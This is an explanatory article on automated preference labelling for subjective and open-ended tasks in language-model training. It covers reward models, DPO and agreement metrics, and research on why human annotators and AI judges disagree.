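# Automated preference labelling for subjective and open-ended tasks in model training

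## Automated preference labels and what makes a task subjective

In automated preference labelling, developers use a language model to judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, then train a language model on those judgments. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt in any plausible way, good or bad, so developers train it further on comparisons between responses. The recorded result of each comparison is a preference label, and the language model that produces it is an automated judge.

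Some requests need no judge because a program can check the response, for example by running code or checking the answer to a sum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, describes a separate training method that bases its rewards on such checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) points to the gap this leaves in open-ended work, where no program can settle whether an answer is correct. Preference labels cover much of that gap. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists typical cases, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. If a judge's verdicts on poems look unreliable, a developer can remove the poetry prompts, which makes the remaining labels cleaner but may give the trained model less practice at poems.

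At first, people supplied the labels. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors compared summaries of Reddit posts. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback began in 2022, when Anthropic had a model use a set of written principles to pick the more harmless of two outputs, as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes. A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels. AI feedback has since become the default, according to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on these training methods. Price is a large part of the reason. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. But leading developers still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody has established the right balance of human and AI labels across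 all kinds of task.

### The loop on one prompt

Take the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". The developer starts by sampling two responses from the model in training, known as the policy. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put this very request to 25 models, 50 times each, and most of the replies fell into two clusters: a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Suppose the sample contains one of each. (Two rivers would be a likelier draw. In 79% of the cases that Jiang and colleagues examined, a single model's answers to the same open-ended request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired answers fall between 0.1 and 0.2. The judge then has to choose between two wordings of one idea.)

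In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the request with its two candidate responses, and a closing cue for the preferred one. The judge's next word should be "1" or "2", and the developer records the probability it assigns to each. Suppose the river response comes first and gets 0.7. Order can affect the result, so the developer swaps the two responses and runs the judge again. This time the river response gets 0.5, so its average is 0.6. Lee and colleagues also found that having the judge write out its reasons before the verdict consistently brought its choices closer to those of human annotators.

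The developer now stores the prompt, both metaphors and the verdict. A soft label keeps the 0.6, while a hard label records only that "river" won and loses the information that the judge was nearly undecided.

Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to compare the results with a baseline trained on neither. For summaries, people preferred the AI-labelled policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The two policies performed almost equally well, but these tasks are quite different from writing metaphors. When the team measured how often the AI judge's choices matched those of human annotators on summaries, they also excluded close calls by using only pairs on which the annotators had chosen with high confidence.

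### Two ways to train on a label

The older route fits a reward model, a second model that gives any single response a score. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. To reproduce the soft label of 0.6, the reward model must score the river about 0.4 points above the weaver. With a hard label, the training loss is −log sigmoid(r_river − r_weaver), which keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so this pair would push the scores apart indefinitely if other pairs did not limit the gap.

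The formula assumes that each response has one score, the same for everybody. Suppose half of all readers firmly prefer the river and the other half the weaver. The best fit gives both metaphors the same score, just as it would if no reader could tell them apart. The scores therefore don't distinguish divided taste from indifference, which is harmless for most summaries of a Reddit post but much less so for poems.

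Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only a small sample of comparisons. OpenAI found that optimizing harder for the score eventually produced summaries that its labellers rated worse. One such summary on its page, of a post by someone who wanted to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

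The other route trains the policy directly on the labels. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training on a labelled pair makes the policy more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected one. DPO measures both changes against a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The adjustment is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves.

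No separate reward model is necessary because the policy already contains an implied one. The mathematics of the penalised objective gives each response a reward of

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the frozen copy)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is an ordinary classification loss. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues matched or improved on reinforcement learning in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

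Lee and colleagues also tested a variant without stored comparisons, in which the judge scores each new response from 1 to 10 during training and the score is the reward. Whichever of these methods a developer chooses, a slight preference between two metaphors ends up training the model to favour rivers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the underlying change statistically, as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that a model does. For the metaphors, even the human probability depends on which humans the developer has in mind.

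### Open-ended, subjective, creative, unverifiable

These four words name different properties, though people use them more or less interchangeably for prompts like this one. Whether a judge's verdict can be wrong at all depends on which property the prompt has.

- An open-ended task has many acceptable answers that differ in substance.
- A subjective task is one on which informed people can rank the same responses differently without any of them being mistaken.
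- A creative task asks for something invented, and originality counts towards the quality of the answer.
- An unverifiable task has no answer that a program or a known result can check.

The metaphor request has all four properties, but other requests have only some of them. Apart from the theorem, the examples below come from Infinity-Chat, the collection of real user requests that Jiang and colleagues assembled.

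| Request | Open-ended | Subjective | Creative | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a metaphor about time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prove a hard theorem that has several quite different proofs | yes | no | often | no |
| Give an example of a linear graph | yes | no | no | no |
| Choose between new Zara and used Adidas sneakers | no | yes | no | yes |
| Is there life on other planets? | no | no | no | yes, for now |

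Proving the theorem is the clearest example of a task that is open-ended without being a matter of taste. The proofs may have almost nothing in common, yet a proof checker can accept or reject each one, and a judge that prefers an invalid proof to a valid one has made a mistake. If the judge is instead asked which of two valid proofs is more elegant, the task becomes subjective, even though the prompt is the same. Whether a task is subjective therefore depends on both the prompt and the question the judge has to answer about it.

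The sneaker request has only two options, and people who weigh price, wear and looks differently will disagree about which to choose however much they learn about shoes. Jiang and colleagues still class the request as open-ended, presumably because a response can argue for either pair in many ways. That is a looser sense of the word than the one above. People also disagree about the question about other planets, and no one can settle it today. Unlike the choice of sneakers, though, it has a factual answer, so a judge that favours a flat "no" may be favouring a false answer.

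Many creative requests have a checkable part. For example, a program can check whether a response to "Write a sentence where the last word is 'apple'" ends with that word, but the rest is a matter of taste. Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for scoring a response, split the assessment into many more parts.

Whether people disagree also depends on the pair of responses they compare. Readers may disagree over the river and the weaver, but hardly anyone would choose the garbled gymnastics summary over a clean one. Calling a prompt subjective is shorthand for saying that it tends to produce pairs on which people disagree. A pair shows diverging preferences when people disagree because they apply different standards, not because some of them made mistakes. In its work on summaries, OpenAI argued that where people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' own labels are probably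 the wrong gold standard, and developers should hire labellers from the groups that the model will affect.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Since a subjective pair has no answer key, researchers mostly assess judges by how often they agree with each other or with people. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict, and it can make them look much better than they are.

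Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs. Each picks response A 80 times, and they agree on 74 pairs. Now imagine two judges who never read the responses and pick A at random 80% of the time. Both would say A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both would say B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the real judges fill:

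kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judges' 74% agreement is only six percentage points above chance. If each judge had picked A only half the time, the same 74% would have given a kappa of 0.48.

Whether the correction is fair depends on why the judges favour A. If A is the response that comes first in the prompt, this preference is position bias, which Lee and colleagues found to be especially common in smaller judges, and kappa should discount the agreement it produces. If A always comes from a much stronger model, both judges may have good reason to pick it 80% of the time, but kappa discounts that agreement too. A low kappa on a lopsided set of pairs is therefore weaker evidence of bad judging than it seems, and is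 easier to interpret alongside the share of A verdicts.

Divided taste also limits how often a judge can agree with people. If readers split 60 to 40 over the two metaphors, a judge that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen readers will match each other only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a score of 60% could come from a poor judge on pairs where most readers agree, or from the best possible judge on this pair.

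### How common such requests are

Infinity-Chat gives a rough count of open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 single-turn requests from WildChat, a large public log of ChatGPT conversations, keeping only those that were in English, harmless, addressed to GPT-4 models and between 15 and 200 characters long. They had GPT-4o sort these by whether a request has one best response or several valid ones. It classed 26,070 (about 70%) as open-ended and 8,817 (about 24%) as closed-ended.

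Of the requests that GPT-4o classed as open-ended, 58.0% asked for creative content, 23.6% for an explanation of a concept, 22.2% for speculation about a hypothetical and 15.2% for brainstorming. Requests for help with a decision, like the one about sneakers, made up 2.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one request can fall into several categories. Open-ended requests for creative content made up about 40% of the original 37,426.

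Even 40% may be too high for chatbot use in general, because the length limit excludes anyone who pasted in a page of code or a long document, and those users often want something checkable. The sorting is fairly accurate. Jiang and colleagues showed 100 of the requests to three people each, and the majority judged 89% to be open-ended. People agreed less on how open-ended the requests were. About 19% of the answers put the number of reasonable alternatives below three and 35% put it above twenty, sometimes for the same request. Infinity-Chat also contains human ratings of responses, which allow a direct test of automated judges.

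The creative share appears smaller in figures for ChatGPT as a whole. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29% of use, and writing and information-seeking at 24% each. Writing had fallen from 36%, and much of it is editing. The same three uses still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, while multimedia grew fastest and reached 7.8% of messages. None of these categories isolates subjective requests. Practical guidance, for example, includes both tutoring, where answers are often right or wrong, and personal advice, where sensible people could easily prefer different replies.

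## Why judges disagree on subjective prompts

When two judges choose different metaphors about time, the developer needs to know whether one of them has made a mistake. Often neither has. Two judges, whether people or models, can end up on opposite sides of a pair for at least four reasons:

- Error: one judge misread a response or missed a false statement in it.
- An underspecified prompt: the request has several reasonable readings, and the judges assessed the responses against different ones.
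- Different standards: the judges read the request the same way and noticed the same things about the responses, but care about those things to different degrees.
- Instability: at least one judge has no settled verdict on the pair and might choose the other response on another day.

A developer can roughly separate these reasons by changing one thing at a time and asking again. The developer can first test for instability by showing each judge the same pair with the responses in the opposite order. If a judge now prefers the other response, there is little point in asking which standard it applies. If both judges keep their preferences, the developer can add detail to the prompt, for example that the metaphor is for a eulogy. Judges who now agree were probably interpreting the prompt differently before. If they still disagree, the developer can point out any false statement or ignored instruction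 in the responses. A judge that then changes its preference had probably overlooked the problem. Any remaining disagreement most likely comes from different standards. The developer can check this further by asking about particular qualities, because judges with different standards may agree that the weaver metaphor is more original and the river metaphor clearer, but still prefer different responses.

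The steps do not cleanly separate the reasons for disagreement. Two readers who prefer different lengths of answer have different standards, but adding "in one sentence" to the prompt might bring them to agree. The judge's instructions can also be vague. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe annotators who must rate how "helpful" a response is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can be consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. The developer has to find out how each annotator interpreted the word.

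### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree, using two collections of human labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mainly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs. Four annotators compared each pair and either called it a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including samples with high disagreement that its original release left out. Three to five annotators per pair scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

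A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. However, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in a larger share of pairs in HelpSteer2 (15%) than in MultiPref (11%).

Agreement was low in both datasets, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weighting penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a pair of strong, opposite preferences lowers the score much more than a slight preference paired with a tie.

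To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the reasons into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the reasons (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

| Reason | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
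| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two regional hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Task underspecification | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | An unsuitable algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | How to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
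| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum in garbled notation | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can divide people for several reasons. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little, but length is the most common reason in both datasets by a wide margin. Much of the disagreement has nothing to do with poetry. The question about hot pots has a largely factual answer, and people split over how to lay it out. The PostgreSQL request is an example of an underspecified prompt. In one response the model introduces itself as a database server, and in the other it shows a command prompt and waits for input.

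Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The ten categories broadly support this, with two reservations. First, the "errors" category includes both cases where one annotator missed an error and cases where both saw it but only one minded. Second, the datasets contain no repeat judgments by the same annotator on the same pair, so none of the categories can account for annotators changing their minds. Someone who would have picked the other bean recipe a day later is counted as having a different aesthetic taste.

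### Reward models stay decisive on divided pairs

A reward model should give two responses similar scores if it has learned that people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using reward models they trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained some on the majority verdict for each pair, which is standard practice, and others on every annotator's verdict separately.

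They then checked whether a small gap between the two scores was a sign of deep division. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that is not divided. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and training on every verdict did not help. Two larger published reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

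Another kind of reward model, which learns to predict the 1-to-5 scores directly, shows the same problem. When it was trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where people agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie and 1.22 where they diverged. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on divided pairs as similar to those on agreed ones. That slightly overstates the similarity for this model, since 1.22 is about halfway between the other two figures. But the gap should shrink as people become more deeply divided, and it instead grew to 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

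Bradley-Terry's equal scores for an evenly divided pair don't help here because the models had not seen the test pairs before and had to score them by general features of the responses. If longer answers usually win in the training data, a model will probably score the longer answer higher even when readers disagree about whether the extra length is better. Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response, and these were better at identifying divided pairs.

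Automated judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave one the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| How people had judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

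On MultiPref, the judge often identified when two responses were about equally good, but it was as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they clearly preferred one response. This pattern is weaker on HelpSteer2, where it holds fully only for the deeply divided pairs.

The judge also tended to favour the same kind of response. When MultiPref annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a potentially harmful request, the judge chose the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of the request and 6.94 to those that asked the user for clarification, though both approaches are reasonable. A policy trained on these judgements would learn to guess what the user meant more often than to ask.

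### Judges agree on the qualities and still pick different winners

Zhang and colleagues inferred people's standards from their disagreements. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach with automated judges by asking about the qualities of the responses separately from the winner. Their study, released that September by researchers at Meta and three universities, splits a verdict into two stages. In perception, the judge compares the responses on individual attributes such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. In prioritisation, it weighs those attributes to reach a verdict.

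Cao and colleagues ran 21 judges, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, on 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources. For each of 87 attributes, the judge picked the response that had more of it, without rating whether that was good. They asked about each attribute in a separate call and repeated the call with the responses in the opposite order, making 182.7 million calls in total. They kept a reading only if the judge picked the same response both times.

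Judges who had chosen different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute readings they could compare, not far below the 91.9% for judges who had chosen the same winner. Random answers would agree half the time. These figures come from the full collection but leave out the two smallest judges, which tended to pick whichever response came second. With all 21 judges included, agreement between judges who chose different winners falls to 83.6%.

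One pair of responses answers the question "What's the best home workout routine?" Response A says that it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. Response B lists six exercises and mentions some cardio. Of the 19 judges, 8 chose A and 11 chose B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reading found A more insightful. The judges seem to have found the same differences between the responses but disagreed about which mattered more.

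To estimate how much each attribute matters to a judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to its verdicts:

P(judge picks A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B and 0 if it gave no consistent reading. Each w is the weight of that attribute in the judge's verdicts, and b is any general lean towards A or B. For the workout, suppose that only insight and specificity count, b is zero, and two judges both find more insight in A and more specificity in B. A judge with a weight of 1.0 on insight and 0.4 on specificity gets a total of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and picks A with a probability of about 0.65. A judge with the two weights swapped picks A with a probability of about 0.35, although both read the responses identically.

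The fitted models correctly predicted about 82% of the judges' own verdicts. When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, the two sets matched closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. Differences in how the judges read the responses don't fully explain this gap, because the correlation was about the same, at 0.58, when Cao and colleagues replaced every judge's readings with the majority reading and refitted the weights. With those shared readings, Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, while Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to a correct answer.

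Cao and colleagues also looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 attribute readings in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% where at least one reading conflicted. They may have weighted the attributes differently. The disagreement could also come from random variation, attributes that at least one judge could not read, or differences in degree, since the readings record which response is funnier but not by how much. Among cases with at least 40 readings in common, the disagreement rate falls to 7.5%, which suggests that missing readings explain part of it. Those cases may also be easier, because the differences between the responses are plain enough for both judges to see.

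A small test with people gave a similar result. Seven raters judged 21 pairs of responses on which the models had disagreed, and answered two or three attribute questions about each pair. They agreed 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes. For one pair, about a pun on stolen lamps, the majority of people and the majority of models agreed on the attributes but preferred different responses. Cao and colleagues picked these pairs because the differences were easy to inspect, so the test shows that the pattern occurs in people, but not how common it is.

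### How far the agreement goes

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues selected 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the verdicts had gone to the less popular response. Judges agreed about attributes on 84.3% of comparisons and about the winner on 49.8%. Only the first figure is informative, because selecting pairs this way guarantees low agreement on the winner.

The filter on attribute readings matters more. An attribute answer counted only if the judge gave it twice, but judges chose the overall winner only once. Dropping unstable attribute answers makes agreement on attributes look higher relative to agreement on the winner. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading for both, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on the winner, so the advantage disappeared. The filter also removes most of the data. Where the judges chose different winners, both gave a usable reading for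 only about 22% of the attribute questions. So the 85.9% figure shows only that judges usually agree on the differences they can both identify reliably, not that they see responses the same way.

Agreement also varies a great deal between attributes. The table covers cases where two judges, out of all 21, chose different winners.

| Attribute | Agreement | Share of cases where both judges gave a usable reading |
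|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Humour | 92.2% | 4.8% |
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Creativity | 90.0% | 17.0% |
| Originality | 80.1% | 20.3% |
| Clarity | 70.1% | 26.7% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Originality of phrasing | 68.4% | 19.7% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

The low agreement on correctness and accuracy matters because these attributes weigh heavily in most judges' verdicts. If judges often choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is correct, agreement on correctness should be unusually low in those cases. Factual questions have right answers, so when judges disagree about one, at least one of them is wrong, and a good part of the disagreement in the collection is therefore ordinary error.

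In creative work, when two judges both detect a difference in humour or creativity, they nearly always agree on which response is funnier or more creative. They agree much less on which is more originally phrased. A single judge is also less consistent about phrasing, giving the same answer after the order of the responses was changed only 63% of the time, compared with 82% for humour.

Another test by Cao and colleagues suggests that differences in how judges perceive attributes matter at least as much as differences in how they weight them. The model of a judge predicted 82.2% of that judge's verdicts. Substituting another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9%, and replacing the attribute readings lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two changes are not of comparable size, so the test does not establish which stage causes more disagreement. It is still evidence against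 the idea that weights cause most of the disagreement.

Judges can also agree on the attributes of two responses and still make a mistake in choosing between them. In one pair, the user asks for a reminder to buy milk in 30 minutes. One response explains that the model has no sense of time and offers help with setting an alarm, while the other promises the reminder. The 21 judges split 10 to 11, although they agreed that the first was more open about its limits and the second more direct. Unless the chatbot had a timer, the promise was false, and the judges that chose it were arguably wrong.

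### Changing the weights to fit a standard

If weights cause some of the disagreement, changing them should bring a judge closer to a chosen set of labels. Cao and colleagues call this reweighting, and tested it with labels from people, other models and benchmarks with their own answer keys. They kept each judge and its attribute readings fixed, fitted new weights to three quarters of the labels from each source, and tested the result on the remaining quarter.

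Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Differences in length and formatting can explain part of the gain. In the pairs from one benchmark, RM-Bench, the preferred response was plain and the rejected one was longer and more heavily formatted. The new weights could use this difference, and agreement on these pairs rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 percentage points instead of 5.49.

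Results on the other sources were mixed. Reweighting raised agreement by 16.5 points on human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations, but by only 0.1 points on HelpSteer2. On JudgeBench, where most questions have checkable answers, agreement fell by 2.4 points on average, and Kimi K3, the most accurate judge overall, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. A simple weighted sum of attributes seems to identify correct answers less reliably than a strong judge's direct verdict.

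Reweighting works best when labels are scarce. Cao and colleagues tested it on four judges. With 256 labels per source, it beat fine-tuning on all four, but with all the training labels, fine-tuning did better on three. Reweighting also did better on three judges than putting the same six attributes into the judge's prompt as criteria, and performed about the same on the fourth.

Always choosing the longer response would match 79% of the labels in Nectar, a set of AI-generated preferences, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that includes many comparisons of correctness. A judge weighted to match one set of labels would do badly on the other. Reweighting can fit a judge to either, but the developer still has to choose which set to use as the standard.

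### When one annotator gives two answers

Human annotators can also be inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which annotators rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one annotator had rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference in these cases was 35 points.

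The same annotator can score the same reply differently on different occasions. One rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A third scored a reply that gave advice on writing a cookbook, when the user had asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, at 100 on one occasion and 50 on another.

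Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what probably lay behind them:

- In 25 cases they concluded that the annotator had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. The greeting is an example.
- In 14 cases the annotator seemed to have put together an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. The answer about West could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
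- Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, such as a score of 91 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message.
- One case looked like a real but unsettled opinion, about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

These cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for inconsistency. The sorting is also a matter of interpretation, since it depends partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Every greeting predictably ended up in the group where no preference was plausible. Scores can also drift without changing comparisons. For example, an annotator in a generous mood may add 20 points to every response and still rank them in the same order.

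Ghafouri and colleagues measured a related problem, sensitivity to wording, in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two versions of the same dangerous request about a nuclear reactor. Three pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion about other content, and the ratings concern the harmfulness of requests, not the quality of responses.

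This kind of inconsistency can still be informative. Someone who picks the river metaphor on three days out of four has a weak preference for it. But a single verdict looks the same whether the preference is firm, weak or absent.

### What better judges could remove

A better judge would make fewer errors, but the categories in *Diverging Preferences* suggest a limit to how much this would help. If people stopped disagreeing about every pair where an error played a part, the share of diverging pairs would fall from 39% to about 34% in MultiPref, and from 24% to about 18% in HelpSteer2. The actual drop would probably be smaller, since people also disagree about length or format in some of those pairs, although readers may have missed some errors. These estimates are for people, and automated judges may have more to gain because they often disagree about which answer is correct.

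Instability is fairly easy to reduce by asking a judge several times and averaging its answers, but if the judge has no real preference, the average will settle near 50%. An underspecified prompt needs a different remedy. A good judge might identify two readings of "Pretend you are a postgresql server", but it cannot determine which one the user meant without more information about the user.

Disagreement caused by different standards is the hardest kind to remove. Kimi K3 matched 93.5% of the labels on JudgeBench, but between 59% and 76% on the nine sources that people had labelled. Reweighting it to fit each source's standard raised that range only to between 62% and 81%. Some of the remaining gap may come from annotators labelling inconsistently, or from trade-offs that change from prompt to prompt, which one set of weights per source cannot express. Some of it must come from differences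 in people's tastes, which limit any judge that has to give one verdict for everybody.

Even so, future judges may disagree less with one another, for instance because their developers train them on similar data and they come to weigh length and warmth the same way. The labels would then look more reliable, even though readers would be as divided over the two metaphors as before.

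## How closely automated judges match human readers

Researchers usually describe a judge's accuracy as the share of pairs on which it picks the response that people preferred. When people disagree, someone first has to turn many opinions into one answer, and the choice of method can change the result. Suppose 25 readers rate the two metaphors about time from 1 to 5:

| Readers | Score for river | Score for weaver | Preference |
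|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | weaver |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | river |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | river |

These ratings offer a judge three possible targets:

- Majority verdict: river wins by 15 readers to 10.
- Average rating: both metaphors get 3.6, so they tie.
- Spread of ratings: river gets only 3s and 4s, while weaver gets ten 5s, ten 3s and five 2s.

A judge that confidently picks the river metaphor agrees with the majority of readers but not with the average ratings, and its verdict doesn't show how widely the ratings varied. A developer who wants memorable metaphors might prefer the weaver because it received ten top marks. Most studies of creative writing use a majority verdict or something close to it, because that yields a simple percentage.

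### Average ratings from 25 readers

Jiang and colleagues used average ratings instead. They took 50 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat and collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses per prompt, for a total of 18,750. They also collected 25 human comparisons for each of 10 response pairs per prompt, for a total of 12,500. They tested four automated judges (including GPT-4o), six highly ranked reward models, and 56 language models against these human judgements. Each language model's rating of a response was the probability it assigned to that response.

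Jiang and colleagues average the ratings because readers often disagree about which of two answers is better even when the average ratings are nearly the same. A reward model that scores two such answers far apart will teach the policy to favour one of them even though people like both about equally on average. They measured how well the models' scores correlated with the human averages on the full set of responses, on subsets of similar quality, and on subsets that divided readers. For all three kinds of model, the correlations were substantially lower on both kinds of subset than on the full set.

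Part of that fall occurs because correlation depends on how much the human ratings vary. Suppose a judge's score equals the average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the human averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation is 0.6. Among responses whose averages vary only half as much, it drops to 0.35, although the judge's errors are the same size. Something similar happens where readers disagree, because the averages there tend to bunch near the middle of the scale. The drop therefore does not show that judges make larger errors on contested responses. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models still give clearly different scores to the two responses in a pair when readers are divided, which is better evidence of a fault because it compares the score gaps directly.

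The drop still matters in practice because the two responses in a training pair often come from the same policy and are about equally good. The lower correlations are therefore probably closer to what a developer would get.

### Upvotes on Reddit stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to a prompt and other users upvote the ones they like. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better. They applied several filters:

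- Each story had at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals differed by at least 25%.
- The winner was the later post, so it could not have won just by being visible for longer.
- Winners were as often shorter as longer. Before this step, the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs.

Fein and colleagues tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 onwards and used 43,827 older pairs for training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, agreeing with human readers on 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models got 70% or 71%, and the weakest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, got 58%. Reward models trained on the older pairs reached 78%, whether they scored each story separately or compared the two and picked a winner. When the model that compared stories was trained to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%.

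Much of the trained models' lead may come from learning what this forum likes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. They also point out that people upvote partly for social reasons and that Reddit's users skew male and educated. A voter need not have read both stories, so upvote totals don't quite show which one most readers preferred.

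A follow-up with new readers gave much lower figures. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their best reward model to pick the highest-rated and lowest-rated story from each 64. They showed these pairs to 46 crowdworkers, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The crowdworkers chose the story the reward model had rated higher 57% of the time and the other story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

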